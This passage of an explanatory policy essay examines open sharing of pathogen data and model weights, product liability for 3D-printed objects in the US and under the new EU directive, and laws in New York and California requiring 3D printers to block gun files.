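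The case for openness is strongest during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would lift its restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The post praises the proposal but objects that a committee would have had to grant this exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception for new human diseases would avoid that delay, but it would also release some data that turned out to be dangerous.

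A similar argument concerns open model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. As with a design file, anyone who has the weights can use them, modify them and pass them on, and the developer can't recall them. When OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to expose misuse and guard against it. Two students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile.

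Shevlane and Dafoe reply that both arguments come from software security, where a patch usually exists. If criminals use AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, they exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can fix. The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies, which could have discovered the technique without anyone publishing it.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most dangerous data would let developers release biological models with less worry that someone will retrain them for harm. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. Open models would let more laboratories work on those uses, and data controls would do little to hinder that work if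 the restricted levels stay as narrow as Bloomfield and colleagues intend.

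## Who is liable when a product made from a shared file injures someone?

Some people will get hurt before anyone finds a flaw in a design or before a warning reaches them. In the United States, there may be nobody who is strictly liable for their injuries. A new EU directive treats design files as products under liability law but leaves out most files hobbyists share for free.

Suppose a hobbyist designs a clamp that holds a bicycle's handlebar in place and uploads the file to a design website, where anyone can download it for free. A rider's neighbour downloads the file, prints 30 clamps at home and sells them for $15 each. The rider buys one. It snaps as she rides downhill, and her injuries cost her $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

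A woman injured when a 3D-printed clamp breaks could try to sue the neighbour who printed it, the hobbyist who designed it, the website that shared the file, the printer's manufacturer or the company that made the plastic. Her chances depend partly on why the clamp broke. If the hobbyist designed a wall too thin, every clamp made from the file is weak, but if the neighbour printed it badly, there may be nothing wrong with the file.

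### The neighbour who sold it

American courts often follow the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law written by legal scholars. Its strict liability rule covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" who sells a defective one. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, applied this rule to home 3D printing in *3-D Printing and Product Liability* (2013) and concluded that in many cases no one would be strictly liable.

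The usual reasons for strict liability assume that the seller is a company, which tends to know more than its customers about a product's risks and can spread the cost of accidents over everything it sells. *Strict Liability for Individuals?* (Berkowitz, 2015) summarises Engstrom's reconstruction of the argument, which is that manufacturers are usually businesses and it is beneficial to make businesses pay, so it is beneficial to make manufacturers pay. Home printing undermines the first step, because the manufacturer may now be an individual.

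Strict liability has never covered people who sell things only occasionally. Engstrom gives the examples of a child selling tainted lemonade and a housewife selling contaminated jam. Berkowitz cites a 1975 Illinois case in which the court did not apply strict liability to a defendant who had sold a single piece of sawmill equipment, because the sale was an isolated transaction.

The neighbour's 30 clamps are a borderline case. Engstrom would look at how often and how many he sells, whether he advertises, and whether the clamps are related to any other business he has. Berkowitz thinks that someone who sells fifty products probably counts as being in business and someone who sells two or three may not, and she gives 25 or 30 as an example of a number nobody can classify with confidence. A reply to Engstrom in Law360 (2016) points out that Americans were arguing about casual and commercial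 sellers of cars and car parts decades before home 3D printing. That history suggests courts can cope with the uncertainty, but it is still unclear whether the rider would win.

If the neighbour isn't a commercial seller, the rider can still sue him for negligence. Engstrom expects most people in the rider's position to have only this claim. *3-D printing creates product liability issues, scholar says* (Parker, 2013) describes it as harder to win. The rider would have to show that the neighbour was careless, for instance because he printed in thick layers to save time. The neighbour could reply that he followed the instructions that came with the file.

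### Is a design file a product?

The hobbyist who designed the clamp would be harder to sue. Strict liability applies only to products, and the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property". In the leading case on information, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people became critically ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the physical book was not defective and its content was not a product. Other courts have rejected claims against video game makers for similar reasons.

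The rider's lawyer would compare the clamp file to an aeronautical chart, since both are technical instructions that someone follows closely. According to Engstrom, several courts have treated inaccurate charts as products. The *Winter* court also suggested in passing that software might be a product.

Rulings on software are mixed. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the cases as sparse and says courts and commentators have not treated most software as a product. But in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The ruling would still help the rider, because her complaint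 is about what the file makes a printer do.

Berkowitz also mentions a compromise from another legal scholar, Lucas Osborn, who suggests that courts could treat mass-marketed design files as products and custom-made ones as services. Apart from being free, a clamp file with thousands of downloads would resemble a mass-marketed product.

Even if the file is a product, the hobbyist has other defences. Someone who gives designs away probably isn't a commercial seller. Courts have also declined to impose strict liability on architects, whose work is similar in some ways. Many states still use an older version of the rule, which requires a product to reach the user without substantial change. Engstrom describes a case in which Judge José Cabranes rejected a claim over an architect's drawings because builders had turned them into a large building before the plaintiff used it. The hobbyist could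 argue that a printer likewise turns a file into something quite different.

This argument looks weaker for a file than for a drawing, because a printer follows the file's instructions automatically, while builders make many decisions. Still, some of the bars that Kuznetsov and colleagues printed from one file were four times as strong as others, so the hobbyist could reasonably claim that the printing changed something important.

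### The website, the printer and the plastic

Berkowitz notes that other businesses in the chain of sale may be liable for a defective design. But a website that hosts free files has sold nothing, and Section 230, a US law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. The law is less settled for websites that take part in sales. In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site, but in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon was not the seller of a similar third-party product. A website that prints the clamp and mails it to the rider looks much more like an ordinary manufacturer.

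The printer's manufacturer is clearly a commercial seller of a tangible product. But the rider would have to show that the printer was defective when it left the factory, and a bad clamp doesn't prove that. Perkins Coie suggests that the manufacturer would be liable if faulty software inside the printer caused the problem. A printer that makes weak parts only when its owner chooses thick layers is a harder case, because the manufacturer can argue that every machine has limits.

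A spool of plastic is also an ordinary product. The rider would have a good claim against its manufacturer if the spool was labelled ABS but contained PLA and the clamp softened in the sun, but not if the label was correct and the neighbour chose the wrong plastic.

The rider would be worse off if she had printed the clamp herself, because there would be no seller to sue. Unless the printer or the plastic was defective, she could sue only the hobbyist. This is why Engstrom thinks product liability litigation "may, in large measure, dry up" if home printing becomes common.

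### Berkowitz's defence for small sellers

Berkowitz worries that courts could hold amateurs to strict liability, a standard meant for large companies. She imagines an amateur who sells a design for a child's car seat and has no realistic way to crash-test it. She considers exempting sellers from strict liability below a fixed number of sales, but any number would be arbitrary, and some sellers would deliberately stay just below it.

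She proposes a defence for "micro-sellers", who sell more than the occasional item but are too small to be treated like companies. Once an injured person had proved that a defective product hurt them, the seller could avoid strict liability by showing that it would be unfair. The court would consider five factors:

- the seller's experience in designing, making or selling products
- the number of sales and the revenue
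- the seller's ability to spread costs or buy insurance
- whether the product is especially good or bad for society
- the seller's good faith

The neighbour with the clamps would probably succeed. He has earned $450, has no engineering experience and did not know that the clamp was weak. The rider would then have to prove negligence.

Berkowitz argues partly that buyers and very small sellers are on a roughly equal footing, so buyers can fairly share the job of checking for defects. That is doubtful for a printed part, since the owner of the Cozy aircraft could hold the elbow in his hand and still not know what plastic it was. The defence also affects people who never had a chance to inspect anything, such as a pedestrian whom the rider hits when the clamp breaks. It does at least put the burden of proof on the seller, who is best placed to show how many clamps he sold and what he knew.

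### What the new EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

The directive settles the argument over design files by counting digital manufacturing files as products. It defines such a file as a digital version or template of an object that contains the information needed to make it "by enabling the automated control of machinery or tools". The model that people usually share can't control a printer until a slicer has converted it, but the directive's preamble gives a defective computer-aided design file as an example, so the clamp file should qualify. Information in general is still not a product, so a reader of the mushroom encyclopedia would probably do no better under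 the directive than in California.

This is a big change for files. According to figures in *What Shall we do with the Drunken Sailor?* (Heine and Li, 2019), only Greece and Lithuania had extended their strict liability laws to intangible products. But a file that a company first supplied in 2024 was arguably placed on the market then, in which case the old rules would still apply to it, even if someone downloads it in 2028. A clamp that the neighbour prints and sells in 2028 is a new product, however old the file is.

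Free design files have no exemption of their own. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but the exclusion mentions only software. The hobbyist can probably still escape liability, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, meaning that it never supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble likewise limits liability for design files to those developed or supplied commercially.

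A free file can still be commercial. A printer manufacturer that gives away designs to sell its printers is running a business, and it could be strictly liable for a dangerous design. The law is less clear about a hobbyist who accepts tips or whom a website pays based on downloads. The preamble treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or collects personal data for most purposes, and a court might reason the same way about files.

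### Who pays under the directive

The neighbour counts as a manufacturer because he produced the clamp. He is strictly liable if selling clamps is a commercial activity for him, but the directive sets no number of sales at which it becomes one, so European courts will face the same borderline cases as American ones. If his sales are commercial, he is liable whether the wall was too thin in the file's design or came out too thin in the print, because the clamp is his product and is defective either way.

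If the hobbyist had supplied the file commercially and it was defective, the rider could claim the full amount from either of them. Whoever paid could then try to recover a share from the other. A website notice telling people to use the file at their own risk wouldn't prevent the claim, because the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit liability to an injured person.

Many shared designs are altered versions of other people's. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If a shop made the hobbyist's clamp lighter and sold the new file, the shop would be liable unless it could prove that the injury came from a part it hadn't changed.

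Websites face narrower liability. A platform where consumers buy from traders can be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that the product comes from the platform itself or from a trader under its control. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible business in the EU, or whoever supplied the product, within a month of the injured person's request. A site that only hosts free files usually doesn't arrange sales, so this rule wouldn't apply. Heine and Li explain that EU law requires platforms to remove a harmful design once they know about it, but this protects future users and doesn't compensate the rider.

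The table shows how the cause of the break affects who is strictly liable. "In business" means a court treats the person's sales or file-sharing as commercial.

| Why the clamp broke | United States | EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| The file made a wall too thin | The neighbour, if in business; probably not the hobbyist | The neighbour, if in business; the hobbyist, if in business |
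| The neighbour used bad settings | The neighbour, if in business | The neighbour, if in business |
| The plastic was not what the label said | The plastic's manufacturer; the neighbour, if in business | The plastic's manufacturer; the neighbour, if in business |
| The printer left the factory with faulty software | The printer's manufacturer; the neighbour, if in business | The printer's manufacturer, which also answers for later updates it controls; the neighbour, if in business |

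If the neighbour and the hobbyist are both amateurs, the rider can't hold anyone strictly liable in the first two cases, in either the US or the EU. The main advantage of EU law for her is that a professional designer can't argue that the file isn't a product.

### Proving the defect

An injured person in the EU still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. However, the directive requires a court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by the court, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

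A handlebar clamp that snaps on a normal ride is a fairly clear malfunction, so the rider should have little trouble winning a claim against the neighbour who printed it, if the neighbour is in business. A claim against a professional designer would be harder to win. The break shows that the clamp was defective, but the designer's product is the file, and the designer could argue that the neighbour printed it badly. An engineer might settle the question by comparing measurements of the clamp's broken wall with the file.

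The directive also covers cases where the evidence is so technical that proving the defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult. The rider then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can contest all of these presumptions.

The preamble also says that a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This makes sense for 10,000 clamps from one mould, but it may work less well for printed goods. Clamps that different people printed from the same file may not count as a series, since one bad print is poor evidence about the others.

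The most controversial defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time wouldn't have revealed the defect. A small designer who didn't know about a defect therefore can't use this defence if an ordinary strength test would have found it. Claims under the directive expire ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

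### Which countries have adopted it

The directive doesn't apply directly, so each country has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary was the first to do so, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In an overview updated in June 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) listed nine other countries that had published bills: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden.

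Germany has since passed its law, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the week of the vote, confirms. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the rules apply from 9 December.

Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes a law, someone hurt there by a defective file may have to rely on the existing rules.

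National laws will also differ in places. Covington reports that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable flaws, while most other countries in its overview keep it. Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they can show that nobody in the supply chain, including themselves, was negligent. A Danish bicycle shop that sold the neighbour's clamps might therefore have to pay even if it could identify their maker.

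### Can a court find the person responsible?

Heine and Li argue that 3D printing deprives courts of information they used to get from mass production. Factories benefit from economies of scale, so the firms that own them grow large and easy to find. These firms put their names on their products, and courts can use their contracts with suppliers and shops to trace a fault. The same firm usually controls design and manufacturing, so making it pay damages puts pressure on a company that can improve the product.

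3D printing has few economies of scale, so small makers can compete with large ones, and their products look much the same. Strangers upload, alter and download one another's designs without agreeing on who is responsible for what. Heine and Li conclude that courts will struggle to identify the person at fault, and that liability will therefore do little to prevent accidents. Even if a court identifies that person, a hobbyist is unlikely to have the money to compensate anyone or a research department to make the design safer.

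They were writing about the 1985 directive. The new one deals with their complaint about intangible files, but not with the difficulty of finding the people responsible. The rider wouldn't have that difficulty, since her neighbour sold her the clamp and she knows where he lives. It would be harder if she had bought it from a stranger at a market or an online seller abroad.

Heine and Li also go too far in treating economies of scale as irrelevant to printed goods, because designing and testing still benefit from them greatly. Downloads can be concentrated on a few popular designs, as they were in the National Institutes of Health collection, and a popular design should be easier to trace than one that somebody recently altered.

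Websites may also keep better records than many factories. Even researchers struggle to trace some generic drugs to a factory, whereas a design site can store the uploader's email address, every version of the file and the date of each change. The comments under the file might show that the hobbyist ignored reports of cracked clamps from three other people, which would help the rider prove negligence. These records are less useful if people register under false names, or if the neighbour got the file from a friend.

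A contract can help as well. If the neighbour promised that the clamp would hold, the rider could sue him for breaking that promise without proving that he was careless. She couldn't bring that claim against the hobbyist, because they had no agreement. Heine and Li are right that this is a serious gap when people print things for themselves.

The strongest part of the argument is that the person responsible may be unable to pay. A court can use good records to identify a hobbyist, but a hobbyist with $5,000 can't pay the rider's $100,000. The directive lets countries use compensation schemes in such cases but doesn't require them to.

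### Why there are so few lawsuits

In 2015, Berkowitz found no American case law on how 3D printing affects individuals' liability. Berkowitz, Engstrom, and Heine and Li reason from imagined accidents and older cases about books, buildings and saws. Their predictions remain largely untested, although 3D printers have become far more common since they wrote.

The shortage of known lawsuits might mean that printed objects rarely hurt people badly. Most are small, and an object like a display case doesn't injure anyone when it breaks. The shortage could also mean, as Heine and Li would expect, that injured people have no one to sue, because they either printed the object themselves or can't find its designer.

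Another, simpler explanation is financial. American injury lawyers commonly take about a third of what they recover. If the rider won $100,000 from a company, her lawyer would earn around $33,000. If she won the same amount from a neighbour who had only $5,000, the lawyer would earn less than $1,700, which wouldn't cover the cost of hiring an engineer to examine the clamp. The case might therefore never reach court, even if the court would have all the information it needed.

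Injury statistics would be a better guide than lawsuits, but they are likely to miss products made in small numbers. Berkowitz explains that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries from a sample of about 100 hospitals, out of more than 5,000 with emergency departments. If 30 people have a dangerous clamp and two get hurt, there is a good chance neither will go to a hospital in the sample. If one does, the injury will probably still look like an ordinary bicycle accident unless someone asks where the clamp came from.

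## Do shared gun files spread weapons, and can printers refuse them?

Product liability mostly concerns objects that fail, like the clamp that snapped. A gun is most dangerous when it works as intended, so testing a gun file can make it more harmful. A lawsuit over defects also won't help someone shot with a gun that worked properly. Governments have instead tried to restrict the files, and New York and California have passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from printing them.

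### From the Liberator to working guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator online. According to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the gun-control group Everytown, the Liberator was the first fully 3D-printed plastic gun. It fired one shot at a time and lasted only a few shots, so the danger was more theoretical than practical.

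Later designs are much better. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) describes how basic single-shot handguns gave way to sophisticated, reliable firearms as home printers improved and a worldwide community of hobbyists grew. Everytown reports that members of this community test one another's designs and publish improved versions. Open-source software should improve in the same way, according to the many-eyes claim, but the process seems to have worked better for guns than for OpenSSL. Anyone who fires a printed gun has a strong reason to care whether it bursts. Some designers also have a political motive, such as Wilson, who said the technology "will break gun control".

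After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, some resistance fighters printed a semi-automatic carbine that a European had designed for places where people can't easily buy guns or gun parts. They reportedly used it mostly early in the war and relied on it less once they had factory-made weapons.

In December 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. ABC News reports that police think the gun was probably 3D-printed, and Everytown describes it as homemade, with a printed frame and silencer. The fighters in Myanmar had few other ways to get a gun, but the United States has more guns than people. The same kind of file can therefore make much more difference in one place than in another.

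### What the crime figures count

People often call homemade guns without serial numbers "ghost guns", because police can't trace them to a buyer. In 2017 police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns that they had found while investigating crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was almost 27,500, according to a US Justice Department report cited by ABC News.

The report did not specify how many of those guns came from 3D printers. Privately made guns also include those that people assemble from kits or cut from metal. The count depends on how many homemade guns police recognise and submit, so part of the increase may reflect better reporting.

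DOJ's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Monitoring* (2021) found that the bureau (ATF) knew of only a limited number of printed guns used in crimes. The total count was already rising by then, so kits probably account for much of the early increase. A December 2024 Everytown report looked specifically at printed guns recovered in 20 cities. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, cites that report as evidence of an escalating threat. Data from 20 cities can show a trend, but not how many printed guns there are nationwide.

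Police seizures show what one person can make. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) lists several from California this year, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in the bedroom of an 18-year-old in San Jose. In Modesto, investigators found a printed gun and 105 conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun keep firing while someone holds the trigger. Everytown is a campaign group and picked these cases, so they are poor evidence of how common printed guns are.

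Download figures are also hard to interpret. Everytown cites a 2023 study that found more than 1,000 different gun designs in 2,100 places online, and one website claims over 15,000 downloads for a single pistol. Some people collect files without printing them, and others try and fail. Downloads from the medical design exchange in 2020 also far outnumbered the builds that people reported.

### Extra guns or replacements

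Nobody knows what proportion of people with printed guns would otherwise have bought a gun another way. Suppose police recover 1,000 printed guns, and 800 of their owners would otherwise have bought a kit or a stolen gun. The files then added only 200 guns to the total, and printers that refused every gun file would have reduced it by only 200.

Some printed guns in the United States clearly replace other homemade guns. Everytown itself reports that printing accelerated as regulation made kits scarcer. In 2022 the ATF introduced rules that required serial numbers on kits and applied the same sales requirements to them as to factory-made guns. The Supreme Court upheld the ATF's approach in 2025, as Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

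This replacement still weakens the rule on kits. If the rule stops 1,000 people from buying kits and 400 of them print a gun instead, it has prevented at most 600 guns. The files also matter more as kits become harder to get, so evidence from the years when kits were easy to buy may understate the files' effect today.

Printing probably adds the most guns among people who can't buy one legally and don't know an illegal seller. The 18-year-old in San Jose was too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, but anyone can buy a printer for a few hundred dollars. Experienced criminals have other sources. Everytown argues that printing also suits traffickers, who can make dozens of guns without a background check or a suspicious series of purchases.

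Illegal guns are generally scarcer in Europe, so a larger share of printed guns there probably goes to people who would not otherwise have had one. Everytown warns that new designs threaten the laws that have kept European gun violence well below American levels. That worry is reasonable, but the designs may not have undermined those laws yet.

Conversion devices are a stronger case for the view that files add to the danger. A printed device can turn a legally bought pistol into a machine gun, and federal law keeps ordinary buyers from getting the device in a shop. Smugglers also sell metal versions, but printing one is cheap. Everytown reports that one site claims more than 11,000 downloads for a single design.

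New York has also tried to deal with conversion by changing the pistols. *Gun groups sue over NY law* (Vielkind, 2026) describes a ban on selling semi-automatic pistols that people can readily convert with common household tools. The National Rifle Association and other groups are suing over the ban, which they say covers a popular Glock pistol. Whatever its constitutional merits, the approach has a practical advantage because pistol manufacturers are few, easy to find and rich enough to pay for a redesign, while the people sharing conversion files are often anonymous.

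### Metal parts and ammunition

The most common kind of printed gun in the United States combines a printed frame with factory-made parts. Federal law generally treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the rest together, as the firearm. Someone who prints that part can buy the other parts without a background check or a paper trail.

Governments could also require background checks for the metal parts, since a desktop printer that works in plastic can't make good substitutes for most of them. These checks would burden people who buy spare parts for legal guns, but they wouldn't require anyone to inspect the shape of every plastic object. They would be less effective against hybrid designs, which use ordinary metal goods that no country regulates as gun parts.

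Ammunition is harder to replace because a cartridge needs explosive chemicals that a printer can't make. EU law generally applies the same licensing conditions to ammunition as to the guns that use it, so a European with a printed gun may have trouble getting cartridges for it. In most US states an adult can buy ammunition without a background check, so ammunition controls do less to limit the use of printed guns there than in Europe.

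### Are gun files speech?

The US government first used export controls against gun files, arguing that posting them online made them available to foreigners. Defense Distributed sued, and the parties settled in 2018, after which the government planned to loosen the State Department's restrictions. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington State blocked the change for files used to print guns, but an appeals court overturned that order in April 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). The dispute was largely about which restrictions the government could lift, and it didn't resolve whether the files were speech.

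*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that a 2018 New Jersey law made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns or their components to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated the First Amendment right to free speech and the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

Computer code is hard to classify because it can both express an idea to a person and make a machine do something. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court treated code as speech but still let the government restrict what it did when someone ran it. A gun file has even less to do with communication if its users load it into a printer without reading it, but an engineer might study the same file to see how a design works.

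In February 2026, a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on the New Jersey case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The panel accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that Defense Distributed hadn't presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026).

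Each side describes the ruling in the way that suits it. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* treats it as confirmation that states may restrict files meant for making guns without a license. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) says the court relied largely on technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. The foundation is right that the ruling is narrower than the headlines suggest, because another plaintiff might show that a particular file is expressive. But New Jersey can keep enforcing its law for now, as Everytown Law says.

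Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, reports that the court refused in April to rehear the case. The plaintiffs then petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. One of the petition's two questions is about whether the case belonged in New Jersey or Texas. In the other, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. They say appeals courts now disagree about this, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

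New Jersey's law could survive even if the plaintiffs win on that question, because governments may restrict some speech if they have a good enough reason. But a win for the state wouldn't remove the files. In February 2026 California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued a group called Gatalog, accusing it of illegally distributing gun code. Their complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, names two organisations and three individuals. A successful suit could make files harder to find and publishers more cautious, but copies of popular designs would survive elsewhere, which helps explain why some legislators have focused on the printers.

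### What New York and California require

New York was the first state to pass a law requiring 3D printers to block guns, according to Mir's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The governor signed the law on 27 May 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must have technology that checks every file before printing and refuses any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

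State agencies first have to convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, AI and product safety, which then has up to a year to recommend standards. If the group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers, but it must guard against leaks and misuse.

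A separate provision, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans selling printers without the technology. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product also applies to a "gun industry member", but that term may not include an ordinary electronics shop.

California's governor signed a weaker law, AB 2047, on 26 September (text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, 2026). It will affect printer sales only if ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards, publishes a standard for blocking the printing of guns. The standard must also demonstrate that blocking is feasible. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to write its own requirements, and manufacturers have another year to meet them.

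| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and machines that cut objects from a digital design | 3D printers |
| What they must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion parts | Guns and conversion devices |
| Who sets the standard | An expert working group advises, and a state agency writes the rules | ASTM publishes a standard, and the state Department of Justice writes guidance or rules |
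| Timetable | Working group within 90 days, advice within a year, rules within nine months | Checks for an ASTM standard every quarter from July 2027, then rules within two years |
| Start of sales ban | One year after the rules, or about May 2029 if every step takes the full time allowed | One year after the rules, so by mid-2030 if ASTM publishes in mid-2027 |
| If nobody finds a workable method | No rules until the group decides that blocking is feasible | The department can stop checking after 1 July 2029 |
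| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make entertainment props, and others the department may add |

Earlier versions of the California bill were much stricter. Digests in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that one version would have banned sales of printers without the technology from December 2029, whether or not ASTM had acted. It would also have made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns. The final law contains neither provision, though other California laws still restrict making guns and distributing the files.

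Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, calls the law "effectively neutered" because he believes reliable detection is impossible and ASTM will therefore never issue a standard. He may be right about ASTM, but even without reliable detection, it could issue a standard for a filter that catches most copies of known files and misses many altered ones. California would then have to decide whether that filter was good enough.

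The two laws also apply only to sales and similar transfers, so people can keep using the printers they own. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt in its headline, which is true as long as their owners keep them. But owners might not be able to sell them in California, because the state's ban covers any sale once it takes effect, with no exception for second-hand printers.

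### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

Supporters have in mind software that works like a phone app for identifying flowers. It would compare the shape in a print file with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops this kind of search, told the Associated Press that the technology is mature and ready. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but searching for similar shapes is a well-established engineering technique.

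Many photocopiers block copies of banknotes by detecting a special pattern that central banks print on the notes. People who design illegal guns won't add such a pattern to their files, so a printer has to identify guns by shape alone. Many harmless objects have similar shapes, including the pipes and hooks that Farrar mentions.

The Association of 3D Printing, Bill Decker's trade group, supports both states' legislation, but Decker told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to change their designs or print them elsewhere. The EFF argued in an April 2026 post that skilled users would find ways around the filter, and once they published their methods, anyone who can print a gun today could follow them.

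The main reply, from Farrar, is that obstacles may discourage most people even if they can't stop everyone. I find this more plausible for a curious teenager than for a trafficker.

The people a small obstacle would deter may also be those with no other way to get a gun. If so, even an imperfect filter would keep some people from getting one.

Neither law requires owners of the millions of printers already in use to add a filter, which further limits the laws' effect. People can also buy a printer in another state. To address this, a group of prosecutors has asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the United States. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* objects that desktop printers can make only some of a gun's parts. That is broadly true, but in the United States the printed part is often the one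 that would otherwise require a background check.

### Privacy, speech and open firmware

A printer that checks every file for guns also examines its owner's unrelated work. If it sends files to a company's server, it could expose an unreleased product or a private piece of art. EFF complained in another post, written before New York's bill passed, that the bill had no safeguards against the most intrusive kinds of scanning. The enacted provisions neither require nor forbid sending files off the printer.

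Checking files on the printer itself would protect privacy better, but the printer would need enough computing power to compare shapes and some version of the gun library in its memory. New York wants to keep that library from the public, so manufacturers would have to store it in a form that nobody could turn back into gun files. The state's rules could require this if the working group finds it practical on a $199 printer.

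Critics also worry about what else governments or companies might block. Farrar lists protest symbols, repair parts and fan art of popular characters. She notes that there are no current plans to extend blocking beyond guns, and New York's law authorises a library of gun files only. A legislature could later remove that limit, and much of the expensive work would already be done.

New York has separately made it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without the proper licences. Farrar thinks this could affect journalists and researchers who share files while studying ghost guns. California's new law exempts people who distribute gun code solely to develop or test blocking technology, but that exception wouldn't cover journalists.

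The conflict with open-source printers is harder to resolve. On many printers, the owner can change or replace the firmware, which is the software built into the machine, and so remove the filter. A manufacturer could lock the firmware, but the printer would then no longer be open in the usual sense. New York's working group has to recommend safeguards against circumvention, so it will probably have to choose between a weak filter and locked firmware.

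Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* suggests that open-source designs may become unusable in the state and that some brands may stop selling there. Fabbaloo also raises the possibility of a third party checking files for a fee, which could add a charge to every print. Developing a filter is a fixed cost, so it would raise the cost per printer much more for a small manufacturer than for a large one. For this reason, the EFF expects the rules to favour established companies that can lock customers into their own products.

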